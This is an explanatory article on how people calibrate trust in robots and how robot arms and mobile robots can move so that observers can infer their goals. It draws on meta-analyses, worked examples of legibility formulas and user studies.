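# How robots express intent and how people calibrate their trust in them at work, at home and in vehicles

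## What trust, calibration and verification mean

Human–robot interaction is the study of how people and robots share tasks and space. Robots that choose their own movements carry goods through warehouses, clean floors in homes and drive cars on public roads. All of them sometimes fail, so the people near them need some idea of what a robot is about to do, what it cannot do and how far to rely on it. Psychologists studied reliance on machines in cockpits, control rooms and factories long before robots reached the home, and much of the vocabulary of human–robot interaction comes from that work.

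Suppose a household robot loads the dishwasher every evening. Its owner can check the racks before starting the machine or start it without looking. Her *trust* is her willingness to depend on the robot in a situation where it might fail her. Her *reliance* is what she does, in this case starting the machine without looking. The robot's *trustworthiness* is how much it deserves reliance for this task in this kitchen, regardless of how she feels about it. *Trust calibration* is the match between her trust and what the robot can do. *Overtrust* means trusting the robot more than its capability warrants, and *undertrust* means trusting it less.

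Trust therefore belongs to the person and trustworthiness to the robot. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. Neither can be inferred from the other. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) note that trust also depends on the person and the setting, and they reserve the term "justified trust" for confidence that the robot's real capabilities support. Justified trust depends partly on the legibility of the robot's motion (how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the goal) and its predictability (how well the motion matches what an observer expects once the goal is known).

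The robot's maker needs different evidence, which comes from verification and validation. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its stated requirements. If the requirements are that no glass may touch another and that the gripper's force must stay below a set limit, engineers can test both. *Validation* is checking that the system and its requirements serve their purpose in real use. A robot could meet both requirements and still stack the plates so that water never reaches them. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, needs evidence from both verification and validation.

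Researchers worried about people who supervise machines before household robots existed. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that designers who automate the easy parts of a job leave the operator with the hard ones. In her account, the operator has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does, using skills that have faded from lack of practice. In 1987, Bonnie Muir applied the psychology of trust between people to machines, including the idea that a person's trust in a machine may or may not match what it can do. Her later experiments with Neville Moray helped establish that researchers could measure trust in automation.

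### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Most later work starts from Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Others define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 version of that definition was the most widely used, by Lee and See's count of citations. In practice, the two definitions differ less than they seem to, because both distinguish trust from behaviour.

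Lee and See distinguish several ways in which trust can fit a machine badly. One is poor calibration, which means that the level of trust is too high or too low for what the machine can do. An owner who expects the robot to succeed on 98 evenings in 100, when it succeeds on 90, overtrusts it.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the owner tries two robots, one that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 99%, and trusts them almost equally. Her trust has low resolution because a large difference in capability has produced only a small difference in trust. She therefore sees little reason to pick the better robot or to check the worse one more often.

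Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and situations. With high functional specificity, the owner judges each of the robot's functions separately, so she can trust it with mugs but not with wine glasses. With high temporal specificity, her trust also changes with the situation. She checks the robot's work tonight because steam has fogged its camera, and stops checking tomorrow. Someone with low specificity holds a single opinion of the whole robot and revises it slowly.

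Lee and See sort the evidence on which people base their trust in a machine into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it for that). An owner who has only watched the robot succeed has evidence only of its performance. If she also understands that it uses a camera to find glasses, she can guess before anything breaks that steam will be a problem. Studies of trust between people suggest that trust with a single basis is fragile, and Lee and See apply this finding to machines.

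### Misuse and disuse

The terms for relying on automation too much or too little come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that could have helped. A third term, abuse, is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who work with it.

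Lee and See write that overtrust can lead to misuse and that too little trust can lead to disuse. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

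False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in 1 load out of 1,000, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of good loads will sound about eleven times over 1,000 loads, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An owner who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly, but she will also ignore it when the fault is real.

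We can't tell whether refusing to use a robot is undertrust without knowing how reliable the robot is. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had caused unexpected movements and they did not trust it to act safely. If the malfunctions were frequent, the soldiers' low trust was fairly well calibrated.

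### When a check pays

The dishwasher makes it possible to put a price on bad calibration. Let p be the probability that the robot loads the racks without a fault. A check takes 1 minute and, to keep the sum simple, always finds the fault and puts it right. A fault that nobody catches costs 20 minutes of picking up broken glass. Checking then costs 1 minute an evening, and not checking costs 20 × (1 − p) minutes on average. Skipping the check pays only if

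20 × (1 − p) < 1, that is, if p > 0.95.

More generally, if a check costs c and an uncaught failure costs L, skipping pays when p is above 1 − c/L.

Suppose the owner believes p is 98% when it is really 90%. She expects to lose an average of 0.4 minutes per unchecked load, less than the minute a check takes, so she doesn't check. The real average is 2 minutes. Over 100 evenings, she expects two breakages and 40 minutes of clearing up, but on average she gets ten breakages and 200 minutes. Checking every time would have taken 100 minutes, so she loses an average of 100 minutes by overtrusting the robot. She also loses time if she trusts it too little. If she believes p is 90% when it is 98%, she spends 100 minutes on checks to avoid an average of 40 minutes of clearing up.

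However, an error in her belief does harm only if it changes what she does. Believing that the robot succeeds 98% of the time when the true rate is 96% does no harm, because both figures are above 95% and she would skip the check either way. The threshold also rises with the time an uncaught fault would waste. If a fault wasted 200 minutes, the robot would have to succeed more than 99.5% of the time to justify skipping the check. An owner who believed 98% would then be right to check every evening, relying on the robot less even though she trusted it just as much.

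More specific trust can also save time. Suppose the 90% is an average over two equally common loads, and the robot succeeds 99% of the time with mugs and 81% of the time with wine glasses. An owner who knows only the average checks every load and spends 100 minutes over 100 evenings. An owner who checks only the wine glasses spends 50 minutes on checks and loses about 10 to the occasional broken mug. She saves 40 minutes, although both owners are right about the robot's overall success rate.

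The calculation leaves out what a person learns by checking. Someone who looks at the racks every evening for a month gets a fair estimate of p. Without those checks, they would learn about p only from the breakages.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers measure trust mostly with questionnaires. After working with a robot, a participant rates statements about it, such as that it is reliable or that they would depend on it again, and the researcher averages the ratings. Hancock and colleagues found that the studies they gathered relied almost exclusively on such ratings, taken once, after the interaction.

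Researchers can instead measure trust by watching whether people check the robot's work, follow its suggestion, or take over, and how soon. Eye tracking is another measure. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* examined whether people look less at automation they trust more, as its team suspected from earlier work.

Questionnaires and behaviour can give different measures of trust without either being faulty. Lee and See explain this with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they use it.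 The dishwasher's owner may distrust the robot but skip the check because she is exhausted, in which case her questionnaire would show distrust while her behaviour suggested trust.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton's (2023) dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists other contributors to dependence on automation that is always present, including its accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's earlier experience with it. Lee and See report an older result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), who used a questionnaire to find people prone to complacency about automation and then had participants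 watch for automation failures. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those who scored high for complacency caught 53.4% of the failures and the others 18.7%, although one would expect the high scorers to catch fewer.

A robot may raise people's scores on trust questionnaires without changing how much they check its work, and people who stop checking may be busy rather than more trusting. Calibration is harder to measure than either trust or checking, because researchers also need to know the robot's true success rate on the task.

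### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies into average effect sizes, and this literature uses two kinds. A correlation, r, measures how closely two things vary together and runs from −1 to 1. Cohen's d comes from experiments and measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A d of about 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

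Hancock and colleagues collected 29 empirical reports from 1996 to 2010. Ten of them supplied 69 correlations and eleven supplied 47 experimental effects. They grouped the influences on trust by whether they came from the robot, the person or the environment, and divided the robot's into performance (such as reliability and false alarm rate) and attributes (such as personality, closeness to the person and human-like form). Across all factors, the overall correlation with trust was r = 0.26 and the overall experimental effect was d = 0.71.

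Hancock and a largely new group of co-authors extended the analysis ten years later in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). They kept the three broad categories and identified further influences within each. The 2021 effect sizes in the table below come secondhand from *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), which reports that the update covered 142 studies with 7,458 participants.

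| Influence on trust | r, 2011 | d, 2011 | r, 2021 (second-hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.27 (ability), 0.22 (characteristics) |
| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.27 (team), 0.17 (task) |

Performance has the largest value in every column, and this is the best-supported finding in the table. Some of the 2011 figures are weak. The d of 0.71 for performance rests on only two studies, though both found effects of about that size. The d of −0.02 for the person also rests on two studies, but their results were +0.01 and −0.88, so the average is a poor summary of them. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that human characteristics do not matter, since so few studies had examined them, and the larger values for 2021 support that warning. The value for robot attributes rose from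 0.03 to 0.45, which shows how unsettled the early correlations were. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by some of the same researchers, covers automation in general and draws on 164 pairwise effects from 30 studies.

These numbers measure how much people trust robots, but they are weak evidence of whether people trust them the right amount. Good calibration would produce a strong link between performance and trust, but the same link could also appear if everyone trusted every robot too much, as long as they trusted the better ones more. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues called for studies that compare people's perceptions of robots with the robots' actual capabilities.

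### Scripted robots and hidden operators

In much of this research, the robot follows a script, or a person in another room operates it while the participant believes it is acting alone. Researchers call the second method Wizard of Oz. Both methods give every participant the same robot behaviour, so a difference between groups is evidence that the one feature the experimenter changed had an effect. They also let researchers study a capability before anyone has built it reliably.

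In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) had 40 participants talk about personal concerns with a social robot over three rounds of a card-reading game, and gave them a trust questionnaire after each round. Trust in the robot's competence formed early, while the sense that it cared grew more gradually. Participants appeared to draw the cards at random, but the draw was scripted so that everyone got the same cards in the same order. This made the sessions comparable, but a change between rounds might come from a particular card rather than from growing familiarity. To help separate these effects, the researchers also asked about trust in the cards.

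Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that scripts and hidden operators remove the misheard speech, slow replies and wrong guesses about what a person wants that shape trust in a working robot. In a scripted study, failures are usually planned and easy for the participant to recognize. Outside the laboratory, she may not know whether the robot misheard or she mumbled. Scripted studies can therefore be good evidence of how people react to a given failure, but they are much weaker evidence of how far people will trust a particular product after six months. If a hidden operator controls the robot, the study can hardly test how well people calibrate their trust to the robot's own abilities.

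Heron and Lau ran a pilot study without those props. Participants sat alone with a small mobile robot that handled all its own speech and decisions. In one task, they had five minutes to pick a suspect out of 24 by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In another, they had ten minutes to locate a missing robot from technical logs, with the robot's help if they wanted it. The robot offered some participants encouragement and help when software inferred frustration or hesitation, and gave the others little beyond direct answers and brief check-ins. Participants with the encouraging version reported higher trust on a 21-item questionnaire when the conversation worked, but this advantage shrank as communication broke down. Task accuracy did not reliably differ between the groups. Heron and Lau treat the result as exploratory because the sample was small and dropouts meant that assignment to the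 two versions was not fully random.

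## A robot arm that moves so people can tell its goal

When two people clear a table together, each can usually tell which glass the other is about to pick up from how the hand starts to move. A robot arm gives poorer clues. Its motion planner, the program that chooses its path, normally looks for a path that reaches the goal without hitting anything. The path to one glass may look much like the path to the glass beside it until late in the reach. Someone working next to the arm then has to wait, or guess and risk reaching for the same glass.

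Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describe a planner that accounts for what a person watching the robot will infer. They call motion predictable when it matches the path an observer would expect from knowing the goal, and legible when the observer can infer the goal from the start of the path. Predictable motion isn't always legible, although earlier researchers had tended to assume that a robot that moved as people expected would also make its intentions clear. Dragan and Srinivasa give the example of a diary, which everyone expects to be in its owner's quick everyday handwriting, even though that may be hard to read. Similarly, an arm that heads straight for one of two neighbouring bottles moves as most people would expect, but for much of the reach it could be heading for either.

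### Inferring the goal from the path

The model begins with what the observer expects. Psychologists have found that people, including infants, tend to interpret movement as directed at a goal and to expect an efficient route to it. Dragan and Srinivasa represent this expectation with a cost C, a number that is lower for more efficient paths. The cost could be the length of the path, but in their examples it is half the squared speed of the hand, added up over the whole motion. A path's predictability score is exp(−C), which falls towards zero as the cost rises, so the most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost.

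A real observer would not be astonished by a path slightly longer than the cheapest one. The model therefore gives every path some probability and makes costlier paths exponentially less probable. Bayes' rule then turns this into a belief about the goal. The probability of a goal, given the motion so far, is proportional to how probable that motion would be if the robot were heading there, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand. An exact calculation would have to add up every path that the arm could still take, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum using only the cheapest remaining path. The result is

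P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

Here S is the hand's starting position, Q is its present position and S→Q is the path it has taken between them. G is one of the possible goals, and P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to G before the arm moved. C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of any path from Q to G, and V(S, G) is the lowest cost of any path from S to G. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the possible goals add up to 1.

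The fraction compares how efficiently the hand can reach G by the path it has already taken with how efficiently it could have gone there directly. If the hand has made a detour that would make no sense for G, the fraction is small and G becomes unlikely.

The planner needs a score for the whole motion, and this is

Legibility = ∫ P(A | S→x(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

where A is the robot's actual goal, x(t) is the position of the hand at time t, and both integrals run from the start of the motion to its end at time T. The weight f(t) decides how much each moment counts. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, so that the first moment counts most and the last counts for nothing. The score is therefore a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal.

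To find a legible path, the planner starts from the most predictable one and adjusts it in small steps that each raise the score. It may stop at a path that scores higher than similar paths but isn't the best possible. In a scene with two objects, the hand typically swings out away from the one it isn't reaching for. Animators call this exaggeration and use it deliberately, but here it results from raising the score, not from a separate rule.

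### Two cups

Suppose the hand starts at (0, 0), the cup it will fetch is at (1, 4) and another cup is at (−1, 4). If paths are measured by length and the observer initially thinks each cup is equally likely to be the goal, V(S, G) is 4.12 for both cups and cancels out. The distance already travelled also cancels out, leaving only the hand's current distance from each cup.

On the straight path, the hand is at (0.5, 2) halfway through the reach. It is then 2.06 from the true cup and 2.50 from the rival, so the probability of the true cup is

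exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)) ≈ 0.61

which is not much better than a coin toss. Now bend the path so that it passes through (1.5, 2). The true cup is still 2.06 away, but the rival is 3.20 away and the probability rises to 0.76. In return, the hand travels 4.56 instead of 4.12, or about 11% further.

The table also includes an absurd detour through (10, 2). The legibility scores assume that all three motions take the same time and that the hand rises at a steady rate.

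| Path | Halfway point | Total length | Probability of the true cup at halfway | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | (0.5, 2) | 4.12 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Bent | (1.5, 2) | 4.56 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Long detour | (10, 2) | 19.42 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

These probabilities depend on the unit of length. If we measured the same table in units a tenth as long, every distance in the formula would be ten times larger, and the true cup would already have a probability of 0.99 halfway along the straight path. The choice of unit therefore represents how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. A designer has to find this by studying people, because the formula doesn't determine it.

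### A cap on exaggeration

The long detour gets the best legibility score in the table, although the hand travels almost five times as far as it needs to. Dragan and Srinivasa show that the same thing happens with their squared-speed cost. With two goals, every step of the optimization pushes the path further from the wrong goal, and the score doesn't limit how far it goes.

A person who saw the hand move to (10, 2) would probably stop comparing the cups and wonder whether the robot had broken down. The formula can't represent that possibility because it divides all the probability among the goals on its list. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had already proposed considering only paths whose cost is at most some limit β. In the cup example, a limit of 4.6 would allow the bent path and exclude the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa call the allowed paths a "trust region",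 a term from optimization that concerns where the model is reliable, not whether people trust the robot.

To test the cap, they recruited 320 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched one slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it as soon as they knew which. One of the seven versions of the path had no exaggeration, and the others had caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came.

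All the caps from 20 upwards gave higher scores than the path with no exaggeration, and the average score was highest at 40. The choice of cap explained about a fifth of the variation in scores. Dragan and Srinivasa had also predicted that scores would fall when the cap was too loose, but they did not fall significantly. At a cap of 320, most viewers stopped the video near the beginning, while others waited until the end. This suggested that the middle of the path was confusing and that the scores did not reflect this.

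They therefore showed another 90 people only the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal and rate their confidence. Confidence, with wrong answers counted against it, was highest with a cap of 40. People who saw the path with a cap of 320 were also much more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa report a p-value of 0.45 for the higher confidence at 40, which would mean no reliable difference. This is probably a misprint, because their test statistic (t = 2.43) fits a significant difference.

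The follow-up is fairly good evidence that a planner needs some cap. The figure of 40 is much less useful because it was found for one dot, one arrangement of goals and one measure of cost, so anyone building a real arm would have to find the cap again.

### Testing the model on 432 viewers

Dragan and Srinivasa also tested whether people see a difference between legible and predictable motion. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a person or HERB (a mobile robot with two arms) reaching towards one of two objects that stood close together. Each type of reach had a predictable and a legible version. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Others stopped the video when they knew the goal. The researchers slowed the videos down and cropped out the person's head so that viewers could not see where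 the person was looking. For HERB, they kept the timing, elbow position and finger motion the same in both versions.

The legible paths averaged 6.75 on the combined score for speed and accuracy, and the predictable ones averaged 5.73. Random guessing would give about 2.5. The predictable paths matched viewers' expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of path explaining only about 2% of the variation in each case. The benefit of legible motion was weaker for the human reach. Viewers were accurate but slow to answer, perhaps because people have such firm ideas about how a human arm moves that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

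The predictability result did not hold for HERB. Viewers found the legible path at least as close to what they expected as the path meant to be predictable. (The human result is also uncertain, since Dragan and Srinivasa report a difference but print a p-value of 0.28, which may be another misprint.) To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another thought a robot would be more careful than a human. The others expected it to move one joint at a time, to grasp the bottle from above, or to push against the other object as a prop.

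These are all reasonable guesses from people who have never seen HERB move, but they conflict with the model's assumption that one cost function describes what the observer expects. Even so, HERB's legible path helped viewers identify the goal sooner. A planner may therefore help viewers even with the wrong cost function, possibly because moving away from the wrong object is informative under several of the expectations people described.

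### Making tea with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) had 18 people work with a real two-armed robot on tea orders, whereas people in *Integrating human observer inferences* only watched. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant collected the matching ingredients from coloured bins. Participants could start early only if they could tell which cup the arm was reaching for.

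Each participant filled four orders with each of three kinds of robot motion: predictable, legible and "functional". Functional motion came from a planner that searches at random for any path that avoids collisions. The researchers generated several functional paths and used the least legible, so the comparison shows a bad case of functional motion rather than an average one. All the paths took the same time, and the sequence of the three conditions varied between participants. The main test was the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot.

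The researchers measured coordination time, from the arm's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and longest with functional motion. Of the 18 participants, 17 were quicker with legible motion than with predictable motion. In the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible motion gave no advantage over predictable motion.

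The total time for the order improved less. It was significantly shorter with predictable motion than with functional motion. Legible motion shortened it further for 15 participants, but the overall gain was not significant. In the videos, some people identified the cup early, started on the ingredients and then looked back at the arm to make sure, which lost them some of the time that the clearer motion had saved.

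When participants had to choose, 12 of the 18 preferred the legible motion. Participants also rated each motion on scales that included fluency, trust, safety and the robot's capability. Functional motion scored significantly worse than the other two on every scale. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, but the difference wasn't significant on any scale. The study therefore gives little reason to think that legible motion makes people trust a robot more than an ordinary direct path does.

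Participants were also surprisingly relaxed about the functional motion. Some leaned back, but they kept working while the arm swung around, and their main complaint was that they couldn't coordinate with it. Dragan and colleagues suggest that being in a laboratory may have led them to overtrust the robot. Several participants saw intentions in motion that a random search had produced. One said the robot had "tricked" them, another thought it was searching for a cup, and a couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three.

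### Legible motion that seemed natural

Participants tended to rate the legible motion as both clearer and closer to what they expected. The researchers had anticipated the first result but thought the predictable motion would score higher on the second. Some participants called the legible motion "natural" or "direct". Some described the predictable motion as inefficient, or said wrongly that it began by heading towards the other cup.

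Dragan and colleagues call this rationalization. In their view, people found the legible motion easier to work with and concluded that they would have expected it. Participants' ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91, although part of that correlation probably comes from the functional motion, which scored badly on both. In an online follow-up, 16 people first imagined the reach, then watched videos of the predictable and legible versions without having to work out the goal. They chose the predictable version as the better match for what they had imagined about 70% of the time. What people say they expected may therefore depend on whether they have just had to use the motion for a task.

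This makes it harder to design around people's expectations. If a company asked its workers after a shift whether the arm had moved as they expected, their answers might mainly reflect whether it had been easy to work with. Asking them to draw the path they expect beforehand, as in the online experiment, avoids this problem.

### Finding out what observers expect

Dragan and Srinivasa saw two ways to deal with differing expectations. The robot could learn a cost function from each person by watching them demonstrate how they think the arm should move, then working out which cost function would explain the demonstrations. This was hard in 2014 for an arm with many joints, because the number of possible motions is so large. Alternatively, people could get used to the robot's existing cost function. Early results suggested that familiarity helped when the motion was fairly natural, but much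 less when it was not. Dragan and Srinivasa thought the two methods might complement each other.

A person's beliefs about what the robot can do also affect which goal they infer. Someone who believes that a gripper is too wide for the left-hand cup will give that cup a low P(G) before the arm moves. The formula can represent this belief, but the planner still has to estimate it.

A bend in the arm's path that is obvious from the side may be almost invisible to someone sitting in line with it. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten scoring rules for arm motion, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, with people's actual guesses. They designed eight reaches by hand, so that no rule would be judged only on paths made to suit it, and showed 640 people videos of a real arm. Each person watched one reach, cut off at 25%, 50% and 75% of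 the way and then in full. They measured legibility as the proportion of people who guessed the right object out of three.

The correlations between the rules and people's guesses were moderate, mostly around 0.5 in size. The exception was a rule that itself collects people's guesses, so a close match was almost guaranteed. Some rules had negative correlations because they penalize long paths, while the longer videos showed more of the reach and were easier to guess from. The varying video length may also have raised other rules' correlations, since any score that rises as the hand nears its goal would correlate with people's guesses to some extent.

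A smaller test, with 102 people, used simulated videos of two reaches from three angles. The angle changed how often people guessed the goal correctly, but most of the rules, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, give a path the same score from every angle. Dragan and Srinivasa's rule also correlated negatively with the guesses, because it rated the straighter reach as more legible and people did not. With only two reaches, this is weak evidence against the rule in general. One of the ten rules explicitly accounted for the angle by projecting the motion onto the observer's field of view. Wallkotter and colleagues recommended a different rule, by Bodden and colleagues, which uses the hand's velocity, because it did best overall without needing live feedback. They tested the rules with the settings from the original papers, so some might do better with tuning.

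### A crowded table

Most of these experiments put two to four objects on the table, and real tables often hold more. Suppose a third cup stands at (3, 4) in the earlier example. Halfway along the straight path, the true cup now has a probability of 0.41. Halfway along the bent path, it has only 0.35 and the new cup has 0.54, because the bend that ruled out the rival on the left puts the hand exactly on the straight route to the cup on the right. Dragan and Srinivasa likewise note that the most legible path to the middle one of several goals may be the direct one. If an obstacle stands on the side away from the rival, exaggeration can also bring the hand closer to it than people would expect.

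In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested how clutter affects people's ability to guess a robot's goal, using real Baxter robots and 40 participants. The arm reached for an object in a row of five or among 20 crowded together, stopping along the way so that participants could rank their guesses. Participants guessed significantly worse in the crowded scene. Some of this difference is unavoidable because there are more wrong objects to choose from. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the number of objects from that of how close together they are.

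The team compared a planner that followed Bodden and colleagues' method with their own, which treats the target as attracting the hand and the other objects as repelling it. In the row of five, the two did about equally well. In the crowded scene, participants guessed better with the new planner, especially early in the reach, though many were still unsure then. The comparison did not include Dragan and Srinivasa's planner, so it shows only that a planner that does well on a tidy table won't necessarily do well on a crowded one. Participants mostly asked for smoother motion without sharp turns. Many also wanted straighter paths, which conflicts with a method that depends on bending them.

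### Supervising and correcting a robot

Legible motion might also help a supervisor catch mistakes, because she could see earlier that the arm was heading for the wrong place. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people. Each watched an arm try to put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and could push it onto a better course. Left alone, the arm would succeed in either 25% or 75% of the trials, and its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading. Participants believed it was learning from their corrections, but it followed preset paths.

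Legible motion had no significant effect on how well people judged when a correction was needed, although the researchers had predicted it would help. The robot's record made more difference. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections with the poor robot and 3% with the good one, and they made unnecessary corrections in 10% of the good robot's successful trials, compared with 2% of the poor one's. The researchers had expected trust to have the opposite effect. They attribute the result to people holding a capable robot to a higher standard and giving a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

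The study had only ten people in each of its six groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from legible motion. Participants also tended to step in late. When the motion was legible or predictable, the arm had on average covered at least 84% of its path by the time they corrected it, so early clues had little chance to matter. People might use those clues more in a task where a late correction causes problems.

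However, with the poor robot, legible motion weakened the link between how hard people pushed and how precise their corrections were. Some learning programs are built on the assumption that a harder push means a more precise correction, and that assumption would be wrong more often in this case.

### Planners that learn from examples

Newer planners often use diffusion models, which learn from example paths and then generate a new path by starting with random noise and removing the noise step by step. Engineers don't have to write a formula for scoring motions, but someone still has to decide which examples count as legible.

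Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built a planner that adjusts the legibility of a robot arm's motion with a single number. At −1 the path is as ambiguous as possible, at 0 it is predictable and at 1 it is as legible as possible. They generated varied curved paths and scored each by how strongly the hand's position favoured the true goal, giving early positions the most weight. They then trained one diffusion model to generate a path with a requested score and another to turn that path into arm movements. They tested the planner in simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, without human observers, and it matched an earlier diffusion planner at the legible end of the scale.

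In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) try to use legible motion only when the extra movement is needed. Their planner draws an ellipse around the region between the hand and its goal. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the planner produces legible motion. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path. This fits the tea experiment, in which legible motion helped only when the cups were close together. The team trained small additional networks on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of their simulated demonstrations, leaving the main diffusion model unchanged. They evaluated the planner on a simulated arm and a simulated wheeled robot, using computed scores rather than observers' guesses.

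Both teams used a measure that adds up the hand's distance from the rival goal and gives more weight to early moments. On that measure, the detour through (10, 2) would score better than the sensible bend through (1.5, 2). Jacquet Crétides and colleagues combine it with a score for efficiency, but they give efficiency less weight when the goals are close together, which is when designers are most tempted to exaggerate the motion. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a person would understand the motion.

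*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested its method with human participants. In shared autonomy, a person steers while the robot infers the goal and helps. Here the robot also moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, so a user who sees that it is correct can hand over control sooner. Participants' effort fell by 27%, but the average task took 12% longer, rising from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. In simulation, effort had fallen by 47%.

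## Mobile robots that show their path in warehouses and factories

People who work beside a robot arm are close enough to watch its hand, but a warehouse worker may first notice a driverless forklift from the far end of an aisle. She has to judge from there whether it will turn, stop or let her pass, without a glance or a wave from a driver to help her.

When automated vehicles followed fixed routes and signaled turns with blinkers, workers could learn where they went. Newer vehicles choose their own routes. Chadalavada (2016) warns in *Human Robot Interaction for Autonomous Systems in Industrial Environments* that they can seem unpredictable, which causes stress and makes it harder to share the space efficiently.

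Designers have four main ways to show people what a mobile robot is about to do. One is an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the room.

| Channel | What it can show | Who can use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own path | Roughly where it is heading | Anyone who can see the robot | Needs room to manoeuvre, and gives little warning of a stop |
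| Lights and sounds | A few simple states, such as starting, turning or reversing | Lights: anyone in line of sight. Sounds: also people facing away | People have to learn the code, and noise can drown out sounds |
| Projection on the floor | The exact path for the next few seconds | Anyone who can see that patch of floor | Reaches only a few metres and fades in bright light |
| Headset | The whole path, even in the air or behind a shelf | Only the people wearing one | Needs equipment for everyone and a live link to the robot |

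### Driving so that people can tell the destination

The legibility formula for robot arms assumes that the observer watches the whole movement, but a customer in a restaurant may look up only when the robot is halfway across the room. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) presents a planner for service robots that accounts for this.

The planner first works out the route that an observer would expect the robot to take to each person it might be serving. It then scores possible routes by direction of travel, rewarding similarity to the expected route to the right person and penalizing similarity to the others. The score leaves out any stretch outside the observer's field of view, which is assumed to be 120 degrees, and a separate term favors routes that stay in view. The planner combines these terms with the usual penalties for distance, obstacles and jerky motion, and repeats the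 calculation as people move.

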